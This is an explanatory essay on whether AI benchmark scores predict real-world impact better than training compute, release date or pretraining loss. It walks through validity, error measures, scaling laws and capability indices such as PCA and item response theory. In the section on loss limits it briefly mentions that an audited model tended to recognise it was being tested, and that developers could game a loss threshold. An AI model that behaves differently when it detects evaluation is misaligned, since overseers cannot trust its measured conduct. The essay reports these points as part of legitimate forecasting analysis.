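# Whether AI benchmark scores forecast real-world impact better than training compute and release date

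## What is being forecast, and from what

People who forecast the real-world impact of AI start from facts about existing models. Every public model has a release date, some have an estimate of the computation used to train them (training compute), and most have scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Release date and training compute are crude proxies for a model's ability, but they don't require testing the model. Forecasters who use benchmark scores assume that these predict a model's impact better than its release date or training compute does. Anyone can check that assumption against data once they have chosen which outcome to predict, for which models, and how to measure error.

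### Benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, is meant to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a collection of grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. A score of 90% on GSM8K therefore measures performance on these word problems, and it takes a further step to infer reasoning ability from it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report the score and the ability as if they were the same.

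A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks on which many models have scores, arranged as a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard captured on 6 July 2026. It had 548 model configurations, each a model at one setting of how much it reasons before answering. Zhu dropped the rows and columns with few scores, leaving 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, but only 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark. The missing scores were mostly on benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, which a forecaster of economic effects would most want. Most benchmarks reported the percentage of correct answers, but one used an Elo rating, as in chess, so Zhu rescaled each column to a common average and spread. Forecasters often condense a table like this into one or a few capability scores.

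Benchmarks are popular partly because computers can run and mark them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A score depends on the set-up as well as the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up for the same model at the time reached 62%.

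A time horizon expresses benchmark results as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, as the evaluation organisation METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

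### Training compute and release date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by running text through the network in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusting the parameters as they go. For a standard network of this kind the total is roughly

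C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a research group that keeps a large database of models, shows where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes twice as many, so each token costs six operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Some newer designs use only part of the network for each token, and for those N should count only the active part.

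The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The EU's AI Act ties some legal duties to training compute, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover how to estimate it. In one of their examples, a developer used 370,000 hours of H100 chip time at half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. That comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the case above.

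The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute to within 30% of the true figure. Outsiders cannot come close to that when a developer publishes little. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% confidence ranges: a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the middle group, and 31 for the speculative ones, including GPT-4. The top of a speculative range is therefore nearly a thousand times the bottom. When almost nothing else is available, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is a worse problem for this comparison because those compute figures already depend on the scores, and Epoch warns analysts to leave such entries out of any study of how compute relates to benchmarks.

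Even an exact figure for training compute is incomplete. Pimpale and colleagues counted only the compute used in pretraining, the first and usually text-based stage. They excluded the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and the compute the model uses while answering. Under the Commission's rules, a developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one need not count the compute that went into the larger one, so the small model may be stronger than its own figure suggests. Developers also have a finer internal indicator, pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but laboratories rarely publish it, and it does not reflect whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

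Release dates have none of these estimation problems. Kwa and colleagues define the release date as the day the developer first publicly announced the model. The date doesn't itself make a model capable, but it is a proxy for things that do. Pimpale and colleagues treat it as an aggregate of better algorithms and growing compute, and Zhu adds newer data and better post-training. The date is a good summary of these factors for the leading models of each period but a poor one for other models, since a developer may release a small, cheap model on the same day as its flagship.

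### The outcomes, from tests to the economy

The outcomes that people want to forecast form a ladder, with each rung further from the test than the one before.

| Outcome | What someone would measure | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on other benchmarks | Accuracy on a test that played no part in the forecast | Format and scoring of the test |
| Quality of realistic work | Graders' verdict on a finished project, beside a professional's version | Vague instructions, missing context |
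| Results of people using the model | Speed or success with the model and without it | Users' skill, and how well they check its output |
| Adoption and spending | Share of workers using AI, developers' revenue | Price, rivals, habit, company rules |
| Economy-wide effects | Productivity, employment, wages | Pace of reorganisation, bottlenecks elsewhere |
| Dangerous-capability results | Success at breaking into test systems, or at helping novices with hazardous biology | Safeguards, and the effort put into the test |

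Dangerous capabilities are listed last in the table for convenience. They have their own progression of measures, from question-and-answer tests to experiments with human participants to actual incidents.

If a forecast works for one step toward real-world impact, that is no evidence that it will work for the next, partly because correlations at each step don't guarantee a correlation across both. A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with quality of work, and quality of work correlates at 0.7 with adoption. The correlation between scores and adoption could still be zero, because the part of quality that drives adoption may be the part that the benchmark misses. Researchers therefore have to measure each link, including the overall link between test scores and the final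 outcome.

In practice, there are also large gaps between doing well on benchmarks, doing a whole job and having real-world impact. METR gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour time horizon could not take over all jobs. First, the horizon reflects what a newcomer could do in eight hours, whereas an experienced employee already knows the project. Second, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, the tasks are well specified and automatically scored, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such scoring scheme. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites the group's own polling, in which people who used AI at work mostly used it for only part of a task. The essay leaves open whether higher general capability scores translate directly into real-world impact.

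*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In the paper's example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is reasonable to infer that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, since the Olympiad problems use similar techniques. It is much less reasonable to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

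### Measuring a prediction

AI researchers borrowed the term "predictive validity" from psychologists who study human tests, for whom it is one of several kinds of validity. It means how well a score predicts a separately measured outcome. Suppose ten models have benchmark scores, and clients later grade each model's work. Ten models make 45 pairs. If the higher-scoring model also got the better grade in 40 of those pairs, the score has high predictive validity for the clients' grades. If that happened in only 23 pairs, the score would be predicting about as well as chance.

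Comparing benchmarks with crude proxies is a question about incremental validity, which is how much a score improves a prediction that already uses other information. If release date alone predicts the clients' grades with a typical error of 10 points, and adding the benchmark score cuts the error to 7, the score has contributed 3 points. If the error stays at 10, the score has contributed nothing, however well it predicted the grades by itself. This can easily happen because newer models tend both to score higher and to work better, so a benchmark score may indicate little more than a model's release date. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies a stricter version of the idea to tests of common sense, examining whether their scores predict performance on other tasks beyond what a model's general capability already predicts.

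Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks built from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model might score 90% on those problems but 50% on the same problems with longer numbers, in which case the 90% would not be a measure of general mathematical skill. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark that lacks construct validity can still predict well, because any test on which newer models do better will track any outcome that improves with newer models.

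In a held-out test, researchers fit a prediction method on some of the data and check its predictions on the rest. With 40 models, one might fit a curve to the 30 oldest and predict the scores of the 10 newest. Pimpale and colleagues sorted their models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier groups. Zhu held out benchmarks instead, predicting each economic column from the other eleven. Holding out later models is closer to real forecasting, since a forecaster never has data from the future.

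Forecast error is usually measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. If a curve predicts scores of 50, 60 and 70 for three models and the true scores are 53, 56 and 70, the misses are 3, 4 and 0 points. Their squares average 8.3, so the RMSE is about 2.9 points.

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. It compares the prediction's squared misses with those from guessing the average every time. In the same example, the squared misses add up to 25 for the prediction and 164.7 for guessing the average, 59.7, so R² is 1 − 25/164.7, or about 0.85. R² depends heavily on how much the models' true scores differ. If the true scores had been 58, 60 and 62 and the misses the same size, R² would have been about −2, meaning the prediction did far worse than guessing the average.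 A prediction can therefore have a high R² across several generations of models and still be poor at telling this year's models apart.

Forecasters usually fit benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), because most scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If x is a model's ability, the curve gives a score of 12% at x = −2, 50% at x = 0, 88% at x = 2 and 98% at x = 4. Raising ability from 0 to 2 therefore adds 38 points, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10, because the benchmark is approaching saturation and separates strong models less clearly.

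### Judging an existing model and forecasting a future one

Prediction can mean two different tasks. In the first, a model already exists and has benchmark scores, and someone wants to know how well it will do at something nobody has measured yet. For example, a company may be choosing between two models on sale today. Benchmark scores are a direct alternative here to the crude proxies, training compute and release date. Scores could clearly add information to release date, which can't distinguish between two models released in the same week.

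In the other task the model does not exist. A forecaster asking what AI will be able to do in December 2027 knows the date and perhaps how much compute a developer plans to use. There are no scores, so anyone who wants to use them must forecast them first. Pimpale and colleagues compared both ways of going about it. The direct route fits a sigmoid from the input x (a date, or the logarithm of training compute) to the benchmark result y:

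y = σ(ax + b)

The indirect route first fits a straight line from the input to a general capability score z, and then a sigmoid from that score to the result:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

Substituting the line into the second curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also a sigmoid in x. Going through capability scores therefore adds no information about the future model, so any advantage has to come from better estimates of the curve. The estimates may be better because they can use more data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the direct curve only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier (or, for compute, no smaller) model had outscored, but the step from capability score to result could be fitted to every model in the data.

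Forecasting the index first also adds a source of error. Suppose a capability index z is 50 today and the success rate on a benchmark is σ((z − 60)/5), which is currently 12%. If we forecast that the index will rise by 10 points in a year, we forecast a success rate of 50%. But if it rises by only 5 points, the rate will be 27%, and if it rises by 15, the rate will be 73%. A 5-point error on the index becomes a 23-percentage-point error on the benchmark, even if the curve linking them is exactly right. A held-out test that supplies the true index value for each new model would not reveal this error, so a good result on existing models can overstate how well the method would forecast future ones.

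## Setting the baseline with compute and release date

To find out what benchmark scores add, a forecaster first needs a good baseline that predicts real-world impact from training compute and release date alone, because almost any score looks useful compared with a bad one.

### Compute within one model family

A model family is a set of models that one developer trains by the same recipe at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, pretraining loss falls very regularly as compute grows. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two successive tokens, its loss on them is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04.

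Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to their own models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides compute between N and D most efficiently, the sum of the other two terms is proportional to C^−0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces that sum by about 30%.

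Benchmark accuracy follows a sigmoid in log compute instead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write the curve as

y = y₀ + Hσ(a + bz), where z = log₁₀ C

Here y₀ is the score of a model that has learned nothing useful, such as 25% on a test with four options per question, and H is how far the score can rise above y₀.

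In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested how well compute predicts accuracy, using eleven model architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. Compute predicted overall accuracy much better than accuracy on individual tasks. For predictions across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for overall accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection.

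Those models are old now, and developers have since put far more effort into post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) that follow pretraining. Zhang and colleagues checked whether compute still predicts scores after post-training, using thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimated a curve showing the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of compute. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. Across bands of compute, the share of newer models below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

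At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The curves for four of the six benchmarks barely moved between periods. The MATH curve kept rising, so a forecaster using last year's curve would have set the limit too low.

The curve shows only how good a model with a given amount of compute could be. This is useful to a developer planning a training run, but a particular model can lie anywhere below the curve. Each check also tested predictions only about three months ahead and within the range of compute that the earlier models covered.

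### Why compute works less well across families

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models and found that families differ in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. One way to write this is to give each family f its own line:

capability = a_f + b_f log C

Forecasters who know a model family's trend line can predict the family's next model fairly well. They can't do this for a new developer, which has no trend line yet, and a single line for all developers is less accurate because it ignores the differences between families.

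Two older models, Falcon-180B and Llama 3-8B, have similar benchmark scores despite a large difference in training compute. Falcon-180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2×10^23 FLOP, about a fifth as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Llama 3-8B at 117 and Falcon-180B at 111 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The uncertainty ranges of the two older models overlap, but with five times the compute, Falcon-180B should have scored clearly higher.

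Llama 3-8B is also a small model trained on extra data. Small models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on many more tokens than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. The extra operations all count towards training compute, but they reduce the loss less than using them to train a larger model would have. "Scaled FLOP" corrects for this by estimating the compute that a model with an efficient balance of size and data would need to reach the same predicted loss.

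Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Llama 3-8B. A model with about 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 3.6×10^23 FLOP, so Llama 3-8B's scaled figure is half its raw one. Falcon-180B's figure falls less, from 3.8×10^24 to about 3.0×10^24. Using scaled FLOP therefore widens the compute gap between the two models from a factor of five to eight, which makes Llama 3-8B's higher score harder to explain by compute. The remaining explanation is better data and methods, which the formula leaves out.

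Post-training adds more variation, and the amount depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them on MATH and IFEval. Two models with equal pretraining compute may therefore know about the same amount but differ widely in mathematics. Scores also vary with the computation used at answer time. A reasoning model writes out many tokens of working before it answers, and its score usually improves when it can write more, so one model can have several scores for the same training compute.

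The remaining problem is that errors in outside estimates of undisclosed compute add noise and also flatten the fitted line, which can be part of the reason compute looks like a weak predictor. If true log compute has a standard deviation of s across models and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of e, the fitted slope is on average s²/(s² + e²) of the true slope. Epoch AI's middle confidence grade, a factor of 10 either way, corresponds to e ≈ 0.6 orders of magnitude. The fitted slope would then be 73% of its true value across models whose compute varies widely (s = 1), and 40% among frontier models with s = 0.5.

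### Release date and algorithmic progress

Release date avoids these problems, and it stands in for spending, hardware and algorithms together. Their effects multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(operations per dollar) + log(algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose that each year spending doubles, hardware performs 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and algorithms become six times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about 17-fold a year. As long as the three rates hold steady, its logarithm plotted against the date is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend without knowing any of the rates.

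Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers define it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from loss data that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark results and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today would match the performance of a 6×10^25 FLOP run using methods from a year ago. A baseline that uses compute across several years should therefore also include release date.

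However, no single rate is right for models of all sizes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In its made-up example, a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives his explanation that capability has grown mainly through algorithmic progress, so a model's loss is now a much better guide to its strength than the total compute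 of its training run. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run. Compute would still matter a great deal, but more of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The statement gives only a ceiling, so nobody can use it to fit a new curve. It does show that the errors in outside estimates are partly systematic. If those estimates are too high for one developer in particular, a fitted curve will make that developer look less efficient than it is.

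A trend based on release date fails when one of the underlying rates changes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, as it had before. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, separates the trend by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A single trend for the whole industry mainly follows the leading company, so it can miss a change at a company that is about to catch up.

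Release date can't distinguish between models released at the same time, even when their scores differ widely. Epoch AI's table has thirteen models dated April 2025, with ECI scores from 129.8 for Llama 4 Scout to 146.8 for OpenAI's o3. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* takes from Epoch AI a trend of 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so this 17-point range is about a year of progress. Even a forecaster who knew the average score for that month and predicted it for all thirteen models would have an RMSE of 5.4 points. Three of the models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, were released by OpenAI on the same day, 14 April, and score 137.4, 135.3 and 130.5. Training compute might have distinguished them, but OpenAI did not publish it.

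### Pretraining loss as a third measure

Pretraining loss is intermediate between training compute and benchmark scores. It describes the model before post-training, as compute does, but it comes from testing the model, as a score does, so it reflects better data and algorithms. Perplexity is the same measurement expressed as e raised to the power of the loss.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure and use it in shared safety standards, with limits on loss that each developer would cross only after reaching agreed milestones in monitoring and understanding its models. The advantages of loss, according to 机器之心, are that it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and is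 available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

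In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 published models. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left out OpenAI's best unreleased model, which had a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about 17 months at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one.

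The size of the break is uncertain. METR now puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The cause is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the new speed is catching up and won't last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI's later models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the loss per token.

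A more serious problem for forecasters is that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when loss began to fall faster. In a research note of 5 December, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving this raises benchmark scores but leaves loss nearly unchanged, and OpenAI may have relied on such gains more in some years than in others. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

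Kaplan's reply to OpenAI included Anthropic's own loss figures and a similar argument about reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reports, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
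|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Large drops in loss go with large gains in capability, but smaller differences don't reliably show which model is more capable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The problem also occurs outside the shift to reasoning models. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss (0.238) than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

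Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay under a limit. For example, they could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or add another training objective. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, they would have to sell a worse product or lie. The objection is much weaker when loss is used only for forecasting, because developers have no reason to distort a number that doesn't restrict them.

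Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that entered post-training together, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for the smallest model and 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

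Ivanov measured how much of the rise in ECI loss doesn't explain, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov computed each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear formula predicting ECI from loss and release date. The formula had an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the best open-weight models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year. The results were similar for code and web pages, which weakens the criticism that OpenAI's trend merely reflects a growing emphasis on code.

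Loss and release date together are a much harder baseline to beat than the date alone, but Ivanov fitted and scored the formula on the same 19 models, so its error on a new model could be larger. The formula also works only where someone can run the base model, so for most closed models a forecaster has just the release date and a rough estimate of compute.

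## Reducing many benchmark scores to a few

Closed models have benchmark scores even when outsiders cannot measure their loss, but there are too many scores to use directly. A forecaster with 40 models and 40 benchmarks could give each benchmark its own coefficient and fit any outcome perfectly, even random numbers, but the formula would be useless for predicting the next model's outcome. Forecasters therefore first reduce the benchmark scores to one or a few capability scores. This loses little information if models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on the others.

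Different benchmarks largely rank models in the same order. Epoch AI computed the rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, for each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks (0.79), than for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68).

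Epoch warns that these figures depend on which models are in the data. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and an independent, benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the general part has a standard deviation of G, the correlation between two benchmarks is G²/(G² + 10²). Across several years of models, G might be 20 points, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models released in one season, G might be only 5 points, which lowers the correlation to 0.2.

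### Principal component analysis

The table below is invented. Each benchmark has the same spread, a standard deviation of 14.1 points.

| Model | Maths | Science | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Birch | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Cedar | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Elm | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Fir | 70 | 70 | 30 |

Maths and science correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with visual puzzles at 0.6. Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by standardising each column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Ash's scores become −1.41, −0.71 and −1.41. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54, so Ash's score on this first component is

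0.60 × (−1.41) + 0.60 × (−0.71) + 0.54 × (−1.41) ≈ −2.0

Birch scores −1.6, Cedar 0.8, Elm 1.6 and Fir 1.3. These scores have a variance of 2.34. Each of the three standardised columns has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.34/3, or 78%, of the variation in the table.

The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.38, 0.38 and −0.84, so it contrasts puzzles with the two academic subjects. It mainly distinguishes Cedar from the others. It accounts for 15% of the variation, and the third component accounts for the remaining 7%. In matrix terms, each component's weights form an eigenvector of the table of correlations, and its variance (2.34, 0.46 or 0.20) is the corresponding eigenvalue.

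### Factor analysis

PCA summarises all the variation in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis separates the two. With one factor, it assumes that a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

score = λⱼf + eⱼ

where f is the model's level on a latent factor, λⱼ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly the factor affects it), and eⱼ is a part specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are independent, two benchmarks correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. With three benchmarks this is enough to solve for the loadings:

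λ²(maths) = (0.8 × 0.6)/0.6 = 0.8

The result for science is also 0.8, and for puzzles it is (0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.45. The factor therefore accounts for 80% of the variation in maths and in science but only 45% in puzzles, an average of 68%. PCA gave 78% because its first component also included some of the variation specific to each test.

Switching from PCA to factor analysis affects Cedar most. When an analyst estimates each model's level on the factor, puzzles get about a quarter of the weight of maths, compared with nine-tenths in PCA. Cedar falls from 0.5 standard deviations above average to 0.2, because factor analysis treats most of its success at puzzles as specific to that test. This is sensible for forecasting a broad range of work, but it discards information useful for forecasting visual work.

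Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills* because one unusual benchmark can dominate a principal component. It is less clear whether factor analysis also predicts better. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns held out each of 19 tasks in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the other tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 with a form of factor analysis and 1.47 with principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

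### Item response theory

Both methods need a full table, and real tables have many gaps. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to models with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (not its compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Each model has one C, and each benchmark has one α and one D. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

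The scores alone can't determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all the slopes are halved. As with temperature, someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues do this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande (a test of filling in ambiguous sentences), a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

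In the invented table, maths can serve the same role as WinoGrande. For a maths score of s, inverting the sigmoid gives C = ln(s/(1 − s)), so the first estimates of the five capabilities are −0.85, −0.41, 0, 0.41 and 0.85. Fitting the other two columns to these values gives science a slope of 0.82 and a difficulty of −0.55, and puzzles a slope of 0.87 and a difficulty of 1.11. The computer then revises the capabilities using all three columns, revises the slopes and difficulties to match, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

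Suppose a sixth model, Hazel, scored 70% in science and 35% on puzzles but never took the maths test. On the first estimates, the science score implies a capability of 0.49 and the puzzle score 0.40. With a capability midway between these, about 0.45, Hazel should score 61% in maths. This is how the method compares models that have few tests in common.

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, these give scores of 83% and 93%, a difference of 10 points. On an invented hard benchmark with α = 4 and D = 2.5, the calculation is

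GPT-4: σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−3.6) ≈ 3%

GPT-5: σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.6) ≈ 65%

The same gap in capability therefore produces a 10-point difference in scores on one benchmark and a 62-point difference on the other. A model's average raw score would depend heavily on which of the two was used to test it.

### How Epoch builds the ECI

Ho and colleagues estimated a single capability number for each of 179 models, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent set-ups, and others came from outside sources whose set-ups varied. Only models with scores on at least four benchmarks were included. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so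 these crude proxies could not have shaped the capability numbers and can be fairly compared with them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with a different fitting method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The method is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It also allows for noisier scores in the middle of the scale than at the ends. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, they scatter by about 4 points around an expected 95%.

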